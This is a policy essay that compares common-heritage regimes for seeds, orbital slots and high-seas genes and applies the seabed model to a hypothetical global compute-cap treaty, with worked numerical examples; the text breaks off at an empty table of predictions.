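Most major crops originated in what are now developing countries: maize in Mexico, potatoes in the Andes, coffee in Ethiopia. Farmers there still grow thousands of local varieties, and breeders elsewhere search these for useful traits such as disease resistance. A gene from Ethiopian barley, for example, protected California's barley crop against a damaging virus. For most of the twentieth century, collectors took samples freely, and many of the seeds ended up in gene banks in rich countries or at international research centres.

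Industrial countries had most of the commercial breeding technology, and from the 1960s more of them let breeders control who could sell a new variety. The United States began granting ordinary patents on plants in 1985. A farmer's traditional variety usually did not qualify for protection because it was neither new nor uniform. A breeder could therefore collect seeds in Peru for free, cross them with other plants and sell the result back to Peruvian farmers as a protected variety.

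Developing countries first tried to secure free access to all plant genetic resources. In 1983 members of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted a non-binding undertaking that called these resources a "heritage of mankind" and said they should be available without restriction. It covered breeders' own advanced lines as well as farmers' seeds. Eight industrial countries, including the United States, recorded reservations.

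In 1989 FAO members agreed that breeders' legal rights were compatible with the undertaking. Developing countries got recognition of "farmers' rights" in return, but the international fund meant to support those rights never received much money. Common heritage now meant that seeds from a farmer's field were free for everyone but a company's improved variety was not. This was a bad bargain for countries with many traditional varieties and no seed industry.

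So developing countries turned to sovereignty, as they had for oil and copper. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity recognised each state's authority over access to its genetic resources. A collector would need the government's consent, and the government could ask for a share of any benefits. The United States signed in 1993 but never ratified. Its objections included the Convention's provisions on technology transfer and patents.

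Sovereignty also had limits. The Convention's access rules did not cover samples collected before it took effect, so countries could not reclaim the seeds already in foreign gene banks. Negotiating separately for every sample was impractical, because a single variety could draw on many countries' seeds. Veery, a widely grown family of wheats, had 51 parent varieties from 26 countries. Developing countries also needed seeds from abroad, since nearly all of them grow crops that originated elsewhere.

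### The seed treaty and its payments

FAO members adopted the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture in 2001 by 116 votes to none, with the United States and Japan abstaining. Under this seed treaty, governments use their sovereign rights to put certain seeds into a common pool. The pool covers 64 food and forage crops, including wheat, rice, maize and potatoes, but not soybeans, tomatoes or groundnuts. Breeders and researchers in member countries can take samples under a standard contract. They may not claim patents or other rights that would restrict access to a sample in the form they received it.

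The contract also requires payment in some cases. Suppose a company uses a sample to breed a new lettuce and sells $10 million of the seed a year. If it has a patent that stops other breeders from using the lettuce in their own work, it owes 0.77% of sales, or $77,000 a year. If it relies only on breeders' rights, which normally leave other breeders free to use the variety, payment is voluntary. Companies can instead pay 0.5% on all their sales of the crop, but few have had a reason to.

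The first payment based on sales came in 2018, 14 years after the treaty took effect. Nunhems, a Dutch vegetable seed company, paid $119,083 for ten varieties. World seed sales are around $50 billion a year. The treaty's benefit-sharing fund has spent more than $20 million on projects in developing countries, but governments gave nearly all of that money. Norway, for instance, each year contributes an amount equal to 0.1% of its national seed sales.

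Breeding a new variety can take ten years or more, which explains part of the delay. The exemption for varieties that remain open to other breeders also contributes, and companies can also avoid the contract by using seeds from their own collections. Members began negotiating a subscription system in 2013 to bring in steadier payments. The talks collapsed in 2019 and restarted in 2022.

The treaty has done much better at sharing seeds. Gene banks have sent out more than six million samples under the standard contract, many of them to public breeders in developing countries. The United States joined in 2017 with support from its seed industry, which wanted secure access to the pool. The country was therefore willing to accept compulsory payments when they were small and its companies got something they needed.

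### Positions in satellite orbit

A satellite about 35,800 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day and so appears to stay still. This geostationary orbit is ideal for broadcasting because a dish on the ground can stay fixed in one direction. Satellites that use the same frequencies have to keep apart to avoid interference. If they need two degrees between them, for example, there is room for 180 in the orbit.

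In 1976 only a few countries could put a satellite in geostationary orbit, and states could register positions on a first-come, first-served basis. That December eight equatorial countries, including Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia and Kenya, claimed sovereignty over the parts of the orbit above their land. Their Bogotá Declaration called the orbit a scarce natural resource and relied on UN resolutions about permanent sovereignty. The signatories also declared the parts above the open sea common heritage, combining the two principles as developing states had in the 1974 Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States.

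The equatorial countries that claimed segments of the geostationary orbit argued that the 1967 Outer Space Treaty did not define where space begins, and that the orbit exists only because of the Earth's gravity. They were right about the gravity, but it comes from the whole planet and not just from Colombia or Kenya, so it did not support their claims. Other states replied that the treaty banned national claims in space. No satellite operator asked the equatorial countries for permission, and they could not force any operator to ask. Colombia's constitution still lists its segment of the orbit as part of the country.

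Developing countries had more success at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. Many of them had no interest in sovereignty for equatorial countries, but all of them could lose out if early users took the best orbital positions. The United States opposed reserving positions in advance, arguing that they would stand empty while countries with satellites needed them.

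ITU members compromised by dividing only part of the spectrum among countries in advance. Plans made in 1977 and 1983 for satellite television assigned orbital positions and channels to individual countries. A 1988 plan for general communications gave every country at least one position and 800 megahertz of spectrum to serve its own territory, mostly in bands that few satellites were using. Other bands stayed first-come, first-served, so existing operators kept nearly everything they had.

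A reserved orbital position resembles an allowance under a compute cap, because it gives a country permission without the equipment. A communications satellite can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build and launch, and many countries have never used their positions. The American warning was right in that respect, but the reservation still meant that latecomers would find a place. It does not help them in low orbits, where no such plan exists and SpaceX alone operates thousands of satellites.

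Tonga shows that a small country could also profit from the first-come system. Around 1990 it applied for 16 orbital positions, far more than it could use, and after protests it kept about six. A company with close ties to the royal family leased positions to foreign operators. Tonga earned money by applying early, the advantage the plans were meant to reduce, and ordinary Tongans received little of that money.

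### Genetic resources of the high seas

Microbes around hot springs on the ocean floor survive extreme heat and pressure, and their genes interest makers of drugs and industrial enzymes. The 1982 Convention has no rules for these organisms because its negotiators knew little about life on the deep seabed. Few countries can collect them, and Rometius and Wang (2025) note in *Unlocking the global commons* that the relevant patents are concentrated in developed states.

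The old argument therefore started again in talks from 2006. Developing countries held that these resources were common heritage, like the minerals beside them, while some industrial countries treated them as open to all under the freedom of the high seas. Scovazzi (2025), in *The principle of common heritage of humankind and the BBNJ agreement*, observes that both sides relied on the same Convention. He doubts that the 1982 treaty could have settled a question its drafters did not know about.

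Negotiators had removed common heritage from the draft by May 2019. Goonesekere (2023) describes in *International Treaty Negotiations and the Status of the Principle* how the Group of 77, China and others got it back in. Algeria, speaking for African states, said a text without the principle would be like a treaty "without a soul". The United States wanted to keep the principle out of the rules on genetic resources.

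The General Assembly's members adopted the finished text, known as the BBNJ (biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction) Agreement, by consensus in June 2023. Article 7 lists common heritage as one of 14 guiding principles and approaches, according to the Commonwealth Secretariat's *Implementing Relevant UNCLOS Provisions* (2026). The next item is freedom of marine research "together with other freedoms of the high seas", so the list includes the principle each side wanted, and the drafters did not rank them.

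Goonesekere sees the wide support for this text as strong evidence that common heritage has become customary law. Rometius and Wang find the principle too abstract to constrain what states do, because the Agreement does not define the principle's elements or give a formula for applying them. Their reading fits the text better, because governments that accepted common heritage alongside the freedoms of the high seas may not have accepted it as a rule that overrides them.

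The practical terms matter more than the label. A research team, unlike a mining company in the Area, does not need permission to collect samples. Its government notifies an international clearing house before and after the expedition, and again when someone uses or commercialises the results. Researchers must also share samples and data, including digital gene sequences, subject to some conditions.

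Article 14 also requires each developed country that is a party to pay into a special fund every year, at first an amount equal to half its contribution to the Agreement's budget. The parties can later adopt charges linked to sales or to stages of product development, by a three-quarters vote if they cannot reach consensus. A country can delay the charges for itself for up to four years.

The Agreement entered into force on 17 January 2026, and the first conference of its parties must meet within a year. The United States has signed but not ratified it. The parties still have to decide what companies will pay, and Rometius and Wang warn that charging too early could discourage research, since most samples never lead to a product. The present terms avoid this problem by charging governments first, but the parties will face it when they discuss sales.

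### Technology by agreement

Mandatory technology transfer has not returned in any of these regimes. The high-seas agreement has a part on helping developing countries acquire marine technology, but transfers take place on mutually agreed terms. Seed companies can use the common pool without handing over their breeding methods.

The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, followed the same course, though it is not a common-heritage treaty. After waiting for Covid-19 vaccines, developing countries wanted stronger duties to share manufacturing know-how. Under Article 11, governments promote transfers "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as "willingly undertaken". A separate article is firmer about products. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their output of vaccines, treatments and tests available to the World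 Health Organization (WHO), at least half of that as a donation. The Agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts an annex detailing this system.

### Where redistribution survived

| Resource | Who held it | Who held the technology | What states claimed | What they adopted | What has flowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep seabed minerals | Nobody | A few industrial states and their companies | Common heritage with joint mining | The 1982 rules, diluted in 1994 | Training and survey data, but no mining revenue |
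| The Moon | Nobody | The United States and the Soviet Union | Common heritage | A 1979 treaty with 17 parties, then national laws and the Artemis Accords | Scientific data, but no mining revenue |
| Crop genes | Farmers, states and gene banks | Breeders, mostly in industrial countries | Common heritage, then sovereignty | A shared pool for 64 crops | Millions of samples and modest funds, mostly from governments |
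| Geostationary orbit | Nobody | A few states with satellites | Sovereignty for equatorial states, and fair access for all | Reserved positions in part of the spectrum | A position for every country, often unused |
| High-seas genes | Nobody | Laboratories and companies in a few countries | Common heritage | A mix of common heritage and high-seas freedoms | Rules for sharing data and samples, but no company payments yet |

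Redistribution survived best in the seed pool and the orbital plans, and in both cases existing holders gave up little. A gene bank that sends out a sample can keep its own stock and grow more seed. The 1988 orbital plan mostly covered frequencies that hardly anyone was using. The training that seabed contractors provide also survived, and it costs them little compared with a mine.

The countries with the technology also needed something from the countries without it. Breeders wanted seeds from fields and gene banks they did not control. Satellite operators needed other governments to respect their frequencies, because interference can ruin a satellite's signal. A country planning to mine the Moon has no comparable need for cooperation from countries that cannot reach it, and the Moon Agreement gave it no other reason to join.

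The recipients mostly got access to a resource or a reserved place. Companies have paid them little or nothing, and most of the money they received came from governments. Access was worth a good deal to a country with a public plant-breeding institute, but much less to a country with a reserved orbit and no satellite.

### Cases that fit less well

Rich countries have paid much larger sums under agreements with no mention of common heritage. Since the early 1990s they, including the United States, have given more than $4 billion through the Montreal Protocol's fund to help developing countries replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Developing countries also get technology this way, because the fund pays for equipment and technical help. Rich countries had a strong reason to pay, because growing use of these chemicals in China and India could have undone their own cuts.

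Influenza is another counter-example, and here the companies pay. In 2007 Indonesia claimed sovereignty over its samples of a dangerous bird flu virus and stopped sharing them, after learning that a foreign company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. Four years later WHO members agreed that manufacturers using the organisation's influenza network would together pay about $28 million a year and reserve some vaccines or other help for a pandemic. Those companies pay more in one year than seed companies have paid under the seed treaty in two decades. Indonesia was able to withhold samples that others urgently needed.

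In the 1980s, Malaysia led a campaign to bring Antarctica under UN control as common heritage, but the states running the Antarctic Treaty refused. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Re-emergence of Common Heritage of Humankind*, the principle cannot be applied there because seven countries claim territory. Those states still banned mining in 1991, so Antarctica's minerals have stayed in the ground without common heritage.

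A different selection of cases could therefore support a different conclusion. Crop genes could count as a failure, because developing countries abandoned the 1983 principle, or as a success, because of the millions of seed samples. The five cases in the table are also not independent, because many of the same governments negotiated them, often in the same years, and delegates borrowed wording from one treaty for another. Five refusals by the same few states, for much the same reasons, are weaker evidence than five by different states would be.

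The Australian Institute of International Affairs adds that neither seabed nor space mining took place in the decades after the treaties, so their promises to share the proceeds were never tested. The lack of revenue from the Moon is therefore not evidence that a mining country would refuse to pay. The evidence about participation is better, because governments had to decide whether to join even without any mining. Fewer countries joined the Moon Agreement than the seabed regime, even though it required less of them.

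## What would a common-heritage regime for compute contain?

The drafters of a common-heritage regime would first have to decide whether humanity would own the chips, the allowances under a cap, or the knowledge behind AI. Allowances fit best, because they would not exist until a treaty created them. Most clauses of Part XI then have a rough equivalent for compute, but who gets working machines depends largely on who has to pay for them.

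### Chips and allowances

Declaring chips common heritage would take a great deal from their owners, whereas the 1970 declaration on the seabed took almost nothing from anyone. Companies have paid for the chips, which sit in data centres on some state's territory. Only those states could take them, and under the 1962 resolution on permanent sovereignty they would owe the owners appropriate compensation. Stanford HAI counts 17.1 million H100-equivalents, which would come to about $500 billion at $30,000 each, roughly what a new H100 has cost. A fair price might be half that or less, because newer chips give more computing power for the money and older ones have lost value. Even at that price, humanity would be buying machines that wear out, through expropriation on a scale nobody contemplated for the seabed.

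Nobody holds a compute allowance before a cap exists, so a treaty could declare that the permitted total belongs to humanity as a whole without taking anything from an existing owner. It could also bar states from claiming any part of that total permanently. A joint authority would issue allowances for fixed terms. A company with an allowance would own the models it trained and the money it earned from them, as a seabed miner owns the metal it recovers.

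An allowance is more like a mining permit than like the minerals, which lie on the ocean floor whether or not governments agree on anything. A permit exists because an authority issued it, and it has value only while the authority can stop people without one from mining.

The fit is still imperfect, because the companies already have chips. A company that owns two million chips and receives allowances for one million would keep them all but could run only half. Its lawyers would argue that this amounts to expropriation. Governments would reply that they may restrict dangerous activities without compensating everyone involved. The result could depend on investment treaties and on any promises the governments had made to investors.

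Allowances also require a limit on total compute, which some proposed caps lack. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ operations to develop. This limit applies to each system separately, so there is no total to divide into allowances, and a project in France would not reduce how much compute Kenya could use. A country with ten million chips could keep them all and develop any number of smaller systems, subject to regulation.

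### Knowledge and the claim to benefit

Knowledge is easier to share than chips, because one person's use of an algorithm leaves just as much for everyone else. Khong and Mon (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Common Heritage of Mankind*, propose treating the components of AI as an intellectual commons and freeing certain AI technologies from intellectual property rights so that more people can experiment with them. This would help developers who cannot get a licence more than those who cannot get chips, which would be scarce under a compute cap.

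*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) makes a broader moral argument. It compares two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births, and kept them secret for more than three generations. A Flemish surgeon demonstrated a similar instrument publicly in 1723, and within a decade it was becoming standard practice. In 1959 the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt, and Volvo let other manufacturers use the patent royalty-free.

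Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to build it. By "advanced" they mean technology that could both transform life and do enormous good, as they expect AI may. They offer five arguments:

- **Human rights.** People who lack food, health care or schooling have a claim to the technology that would provide them. This claim runs out once their basic needs are met.
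- **Beneficence.** Developers who can do something extraordinarily good at a small cost, relative to the gain, ought to do it.
- **Luck of birth.** A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a rich country. Technology is a powerful way to make such chances less unequal.
- **The tree of knowledge.** Every invention draws on ideas that many people developed over centuries, so its makers owe something in return.
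- **Global economic institutions.** World trade and finance work under rules that leave many people poor, and those who profit from the rules share a duty to put this right.

The argument about knowledge comes closest to common heritage. AI developers use logic that Leibniz and Boole worked out centuries ago. They also depend on people alive now, such as teachers, miners and the taxpayers who fund research. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to this kind of reasoning. He argued that people who passively receive a public good do not normally owe anything for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies are not passive, because they gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from the result.

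It is harder to show that everyone has contributed, including young children and the inhabitants of remote islands. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue, mostly on practical grounds, that it is best to spread the benefits to all because nobody can measure each person's contribution. They concede that a strictly universal claim may need a further premise, such as common ownership of the natural resources that go into the technology. That premise would bring back something like common heritage, but only for the raw materials, which are a small part of a chip's value.

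René Cassin, one of the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), regarded science as part of the common heritage of mankind. Article 27 of the Declaration gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, but it also protects authors' material interests.

A claim to benefit is much weaker than a claim to own. An owner can normally decide who uses a thing and how. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat the claim to benefit as separate from any right to a say in governing the technology. They also accept that inventors may earn more than other people, and reject only an exclusive right to benefit. Drivers everywhere, for example, benefited from Volvo's decision without acquiring any share in the company or its patent.

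The argument directly supports only one element of common heritage, the sharing of benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call their claim "largely mechanism agnostic", so free services, cheap products or a fund might each satisfy it. A government could accept all five arguments and still refuse to let an international authority allocate compute. The claim would also hold without a cap.

### Translating Part XI

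| Seabed clause | Equivalent for compute | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved areas | Allowances set aside for an international facility or developing states | They come out of a fixed total |
| The Enterprise | An international compute facility | It has to keep replacing its chips |
| Mandatory technology transfer | Compulsory sales of chips, chip designs or model weights | There are few suppliers, and nobody can recall a copied file |
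| Production ceiling | The cap itself | The cap is the purpose of the treaty |
| Production charge | A charge on the revenue from each allowance | Payments could begin at once |
| Sponsoring state | The state where the data centre stands | It can inspect the site or cut off the power |
| Compensation for mineral exporters | Help for poor countries that lose income | The losses may come from AI rather than from the cap |

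A seabed miner who gave up half of a double-sized site lost little beyond the cost of surveying it, because the seabed is large. Under a binding cap on compute, applicants together cannot get twice what they need. Each reserved allowance is one that a company would otherwise have used, so companies lose far more under the same clause.

Allowances would be easier to divide fairly than mining sites, because they are interchangeable if the treaty defines them by computing performance. If it defines them by number of chips, an allowance is worth more to whoever can buy the newest model, so reserved allowances would be worth least to the countries they were meant to help.

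A reserved area also came with survey data that the miner had paid for. The nearest equivalent for compute is a prepared site, with land, permits and a grid connection. An allowance would give developing states less than Part XI did unless companies also had to hand over some of these sites.

Annex III, in the text published by the United Nations, also had rules for choosing among applicants when the production ceiling was too low for all of them. The Authority would consider new applications every four months, and its choices had to prevent monopolies and widen opportunities for all member states, whatever their economic system or location. Applicants that had already invested the most had priority. For compute, that priority would favour the five American companies that hold most of the world's supply, so a drafter would have to decide whether it or the rule against monopolies comes first.

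The international facility would run its own data centres and rent or grant computing time to users who could not otherwise get it. Like the Enterprise, it could form joint ventures with companies, and would have to offer developing states a real part in them. It would also ask its host countries for tax exemptions. The choice of host would matter more than it did for the Enterprise, whose mine would have been on the ocean floor, because a host government could seize the facility or cut off its power.

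The most literal form of technology transfer would be a right for the facility to buy the chips, networking equipment and software it needs to run a large cluster. If applied to compute, the 1982 rule that outside suppliers must promise to serve the Enterprise too would fall on very few firms. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each product on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The clause would therefore be either very effective or unusable, because if a dominant chip designer refused to promise, its customers could not use its chips and most of the industry might stop.

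Chip designs would be of little use to a country without a chip factory. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), suggests that making chips may be viable only in regions that already do some advanced manufacturing, and that newcomers have better prospects in packaging chips and running data centres. Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are much easier to hand over because they are a file, but a country would still need chips to run the model.

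The production ceiling would change most in a compute treaty. The seabed ceiling protected mines on land and rose with world demand for nickel. A cap meant to keep AI safe should not rise just because people want more AI. States dropped the seabed ceiling in 1994 and still had a seabed regime, but a compute treaty without a cap would have no allowances to share.

Compensation is difficult to carry over to compute. A cap would most directly hurt exporters of chips and chipmaking machines, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, which are rich. Poorer countries have more to fear from AI itself than from a cap. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who warn that automation could reverse the gains developing countries have made from world trade. A fund for such losses would make sense, but it would have little to do with the cap.

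### Ten million accelerators

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a treaty limits the world to 10 million identical accelerators, the chips that do most AI computing, and companies apply to run all of them. Each accelerator costs $50,000 to install, including its share of the building and power supply, and brings in $10,000 of revenue a year. The authority reserves half the allowances, which leaves the companies with 5 million.

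Under terms like those of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, states would have to finance the international facility's first data centre. A data centre with 1 million accelerators would cost $50 billion. States would lend the facility $25 billion without interest and guarantee its borrowing of the other $25 billion. A state that pays a fifth of the UN budget would lend $5 billion and guarantee another $5 billion. Suppliers would have to sell the facility its chips on fair commercial terms. This example also assumes that developing states can afford to install 500,000 accelerators of their own.

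Under 1994-style terms, the same 5 million allowances are reserved, but no state has to fund the facility and no company has to sell to it. The facility begins as a small office that studies the market and looks for partners. Developing states still install their 500,000 if suppliers will sell.

A third possibility is that foreign companies work through local firms that small states sponsor, as they did in the seabed's reserved areas. Suppose they equip 3 million of the reserved allowances this way.

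| Accelerators (millions) | 1982-style terms | 1994-style terms, no partners | 1994-style terms, foreign partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, under their own allowances | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| International facility | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Developing states' own data centres | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Foreign companies, under reserved allowances | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Allowances nobody uses | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
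| Total | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Even the 1982-style terms leave most of the reserved half idle, because they pay for only one data centre. They still give the facility and developing states 1.5 million accelerators, three times as many as the 1994-style terms do.

With foreign partners, companies would run 8 million of the 10 million accelerators, even though half the allowances are reserved for others. In return, the sponsoring states would collect a total of $1.5 billion a year if they charged 5% of revenue, and they could also ask for computing time. Partners could also step in under 1982-style terms, but the facility would have first choice of every reserved allowance and could insist on a joint venture.

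If the cap exists because AI is dangerous, leaving some allowances idle may be an advantage, since fewer accelerators would run than the cap permits. But companies with money and customers would press to use those allowances. On the seabed, the 1994 Agreement makes a miner wait at least 15 years before it can apply for the area it gave up. A data centre would replace its chips several times in that period, so a compute treaty would need a shorter deadline or none.

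The developing states' 500,000 accelerators would be useful, but more useful if the states pooled them. Fifty countries sharing them equally would have 10,000 each. If each accelerator matched an H100 and ran at 40% of its theoretical speed, 10,000 could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in three months. That is slightly more than the 2 × 10²⁵ that Belfield gives for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Each country could train a substantial model, though probably not a leading one, and the training run would use about thirty times the limit in Miotti's draft treaty. The facility, with a million accelerators in one organisation, could perform a hundred times as many operations as any one of these countries.

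The example also shows how much money allowances might raise. The companies' 5 million accelerators earn $50 billion a year. The simple charge in the 1982 Convention would raise $2.5 billion a year at its initial rate of 5% and $6 billion at its later rate of 12%. At the 2% and 6% in the seabed Authority's financial model, the sums would be $1 billion and $3 billion. Payments could start in the first year because AI companies already have customers.

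The negotiators would have no obvious benchmark for setting these rates. The 1994 Agreement ties seabed rates to those for mining on land, but a cap on all frontier compute would leave no uncapped industry for comparison.

### The danger of spreading the technology

The main objection to copying the technology clauses is that they could spread dangerous capabilities. A misused nodule collector can at worst damage the seabed, but Dennis and colleagues warn that wider access to the inputs for powerful AI could lead to more cyberattacks, automated disinformation and help with biological weapons. These harms cross borders, so the recipients' neighbours would bear some of the risk.

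Sharing could also make competition worse. Dennis and colleagues cite research in which transferring technology narrows the gap between a leading state and a lagging one. The lagging state then has a better chance of winning, so it may join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

The strength of the objection depends on what the treaty transfers. It is strongest for the weights of a leading model, because the recipient can copy the file and nobody can get it back. It is weaker for models that trail the leaders, since developers already publish the weights of some capable ones. Manufacturing know-how takes longer to have an effect, but it could undermine the cap itself, because each new chip factory is another place where a government might make chips that inspectors never count. The objection is weakest for a supervised international data centre. If inspectors watch it as closely as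 they watch the companies, it adds little danger unless the host country seizes it.

The usual reply is to share something safer than the technology. GovAI's report distinguishes three things countries can share: resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and financial proceeds.

The resources a regime could share include compute, skilled people, data and training methods. States could pool compute as European governments pool money for particle physics at CERN, or pay for poorer countries to use commercial cloud services. A cloud provider can increase, limit or withdraw a user's access at any time, which a chip seller cannot do once the chips are sold. But compute is little use without people who know how to use it, and they often leave the country that trained them. According to figures cited by Dennis and colleagues, only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India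 were still there in 2022. Existing public compute pools, such as those in the United States and the European Union, mostly serve rich countries.

Access means letting people use AI systems through applications or an online interface, or by downloading an open model. Governments could subsidise it, as donors subsidise vaccines for poor countries. Users benefit without paying to develop a model, and a company that serves the model from its own computers can refuse dangerous requests. But people still need electricity and an internet connection, and only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

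Proceeds could be cash, shares in AI companies or payments from a development fund. Money does not transfer dangerous capabilities, and poor countries can spend it on whatever they need most. But it leaves them dependent on other countries' success, with no AI industry of their own.

Supervised access and money therefore address most of the proliferation objection, but they leave users dependent on the supplier. A supplier that can withdraw access can also threaten to, and Dennis and colleagues count coercion among the main problems with benefit sharing. The developing states that wanted the Enterprise were trying to escape this kind of dependence. An international facility might reduce the problem if cutting off a user required a vote of the treaty's members.

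Where technology has both beneficial and harmful uses, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think some limits on sharing knowledge may be necessary, and that developers can fulfill the promise of science through tools and services instead. This fits their argument, which is about benefiting from technology, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks common heritage requires a share of control.

### What existing proposals would share

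Miotti's draft treaty has a one-sentence article on sharing benefits. Each party agrees to "collaborate in good-faith" on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally, but the article specifies no fund, share, recipient or deadline. The rest of the draft is more specific. It sets numerical limits, requires governments to report large concentrations of advanced hardware, and provides for negotiations on an agency to enforce the rules. Miotti leaves to later talks nearly everything about sharing that Part XI tried to settle.

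António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called for a global fund for AI, with a proposed size of $3 billion. In GovAI's terms, the fund would share money, which countries could spend on training, data or compute. At the prices in the example above, $3 billion would pay for installing 60,000 accelerators, 6% of the number in the international facility's first data centre. This would substantially help universities and public services that have almost no compute, but it would not change who holds frontier compute. The fund would also depend on donors, whereas a charge on allowances would raise a similar sum every year or two.

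Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention a proposal for a much larger fund, the "Windfall Trust", which would hold a percentage of the returns from advanced AI for every living person. This comes closer than the UN fund to common heritage's idea of who should benefit, since everyone would have a share by right. But it would not give anyone a say over chips or models.

The proposed multinational laboratories would share more control, though with fewer countries. Belfield combines several institutions, including an international agency that would promote access to AI and benefit-sharing and check that countries regulate AI safely. Only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. A joint project of the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs, and agreements with adversaries would come last.

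The model is nuclear energy, where countries accept inspections in return for help with civilian technology. Dennis and colleagues discuss a similar bargain based on "Atoms for Peace", an American programme of the 1950s. That bargain makes compute a reward for good conduct, whereas common heritage would give a poor country a claim to its share from the start. Requiring inspections does address the proliferation objection more directly, because a country that refuses them gets no advanced chips.

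Academic calls to treat AI as a commons differ in what they cover and what they mean by a commons. Khong and Mon apply the international principle of common heritage to intellectual property rather than compute. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) includes compute, but takes its idea of a commons from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied irrigation systems, fisheries and forests that their users had managed successfully, in some cases for centuries. Such a commons has clear boundaries, and the people inside them make and enforce the rules. A group of universities could run a shared cluster this way. Common heritage belongs to all of humanity, and most of its owners will never use the resource, so governments have to act for them through an international body.

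| Proposal | What it would share | Who would decide | How specific the sharing is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty (Miotti) | Benefits of safe AI | The parties, in later talks | A promise to cooperate |
| UN fund | Money, about $3 billion | To be agreed | A target for donors |
| Windfall Trust | A percentage of AI returns | To be agreed | A principle, with everyone as beneficiary |
| Agency and allied laboratory (Belfield) | Access to chips and a joint project | The agency, the United States and its allies | Conditional on safety rules |
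| AI components as common heritage (Khong and Mon) | Knowledge | Nobody would need to ration it | Free use of certain technologies |
| Commons run by users (Garrido-Merchán) | Compute, data and models | The members of each group | Set by each group |

None of these proposals would reserve part of a fixed total of compute for countries that have little, or require anyone to pay for the machines those countries would need to use their share. A treaty that did both would also go further than the seabed regime has gone since 1994.

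## What does the seabed history predict for compute?

A compute treaty that followed the seabed pattern would keep the language of common heritage but lose most of the redistribution. A state that can exploit a resource alone accepts sharing only if joining the treaty is worth more to it than staying out, and for the United States in 1982 it was not. Compute could turn out differently because the purpose of a compute cap would be safety. No country can make AI safe by limiting only itself, so countries with chips may need other states in a way that mining countries never did.

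### The participation inequality

A state that holds the resource has reason to join if:

**U − S + C > O**

U is the yearly value of using the resource under the treaty, S is what the treaty requires the state to share, and O is the value of using the resource outside the treaty. C is what the state gains from other members' cooperation and would lose by staying out, so passage through straits adds nothing to C if other countries let American ships through anyway.

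For the seabed, the example is an American company running a mine like the French and Japanese consortium's, with $500 million in yearly sales and $200 million in profit before it pays any charge. The company's profit counts as the country's gain. Under the 1982 terms, the United States would also lend the Enterprise $125 million without interest, which would cost about $13 million a year at 10% interest. The 1994 column uses the 2% starting royalty from the Authority's financial model, and the last column uses the levy in the 1980 American mining law.

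| $ million a year | Join on 1982 terms | Join on 1994 terms | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit before payments | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Charge on production | 25 | 10 | 4 |
| Interest lost on the loan | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Left over | 162 | 190 | 196 |

On the 1982 terms, joining pays only if C is worth more than $34 million a year. The most valuable thing the Authority could offer a miner was secure title. If a bank would lend the company $1 billion at 10% against an Authority contract but would charge more than 13.4% against an American licence, joining would pay. On the 1994 terms, C has to be worth only more than $6 million a year, so a rate above 10.6% against the American licence would be enough.

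By this arithmetic the United States should probably have joined after 1994. One reason it didn't is that nobody had a mine, so every figure in the table was really zero. Another is that a third of the Senate can keep the United States out, so the inequality has to hold for senators who dislike treaties. Senator Russell Long, who saw a large S and no C, complained in 1979 that Americans would be paying an international organisation "for rights they presently enjoy at no cost".

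In the earlier compute example, the world has 10 million accelerators that each bring in $10,000 a year. Suppose American companies own 7.5 million of them, and a treaty reserves half of all allowances for an international facility and developing states. If the companies can run only 3.75 million, they lose $37.5 billion a year in revenue. A 5% charge on their remaining revenue costs another $1.9 billion, so S is about $39 billion. The growth that the cap itself prevents would be a further cost.

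In return, the United States would get safety. Suppose a race to build more powerful AI could end in a disaster that costs the country $10 trillion. Paying $39 billion a year makes sense if the treaty reduces the yearly chance of that disaster by more than about 0.4 percentage points. If the treaty let American companies keep all their allowances and took only the 5% charge, S would be under $4 billion, and a reduction of 0.04 points would be enough. These numbers are invented, but the real dispute would be about the same quantities. A government that expects to win the race safely, or expects its rivals to cheat, will refuse even the 5% charge.

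### Six predictions

The predictions below assume that governments negotiate a compute cap and that some of them ask for common heritage terms. The time limits are arbitrary, but without them some of the predictions could never be proved wrong.

| Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|
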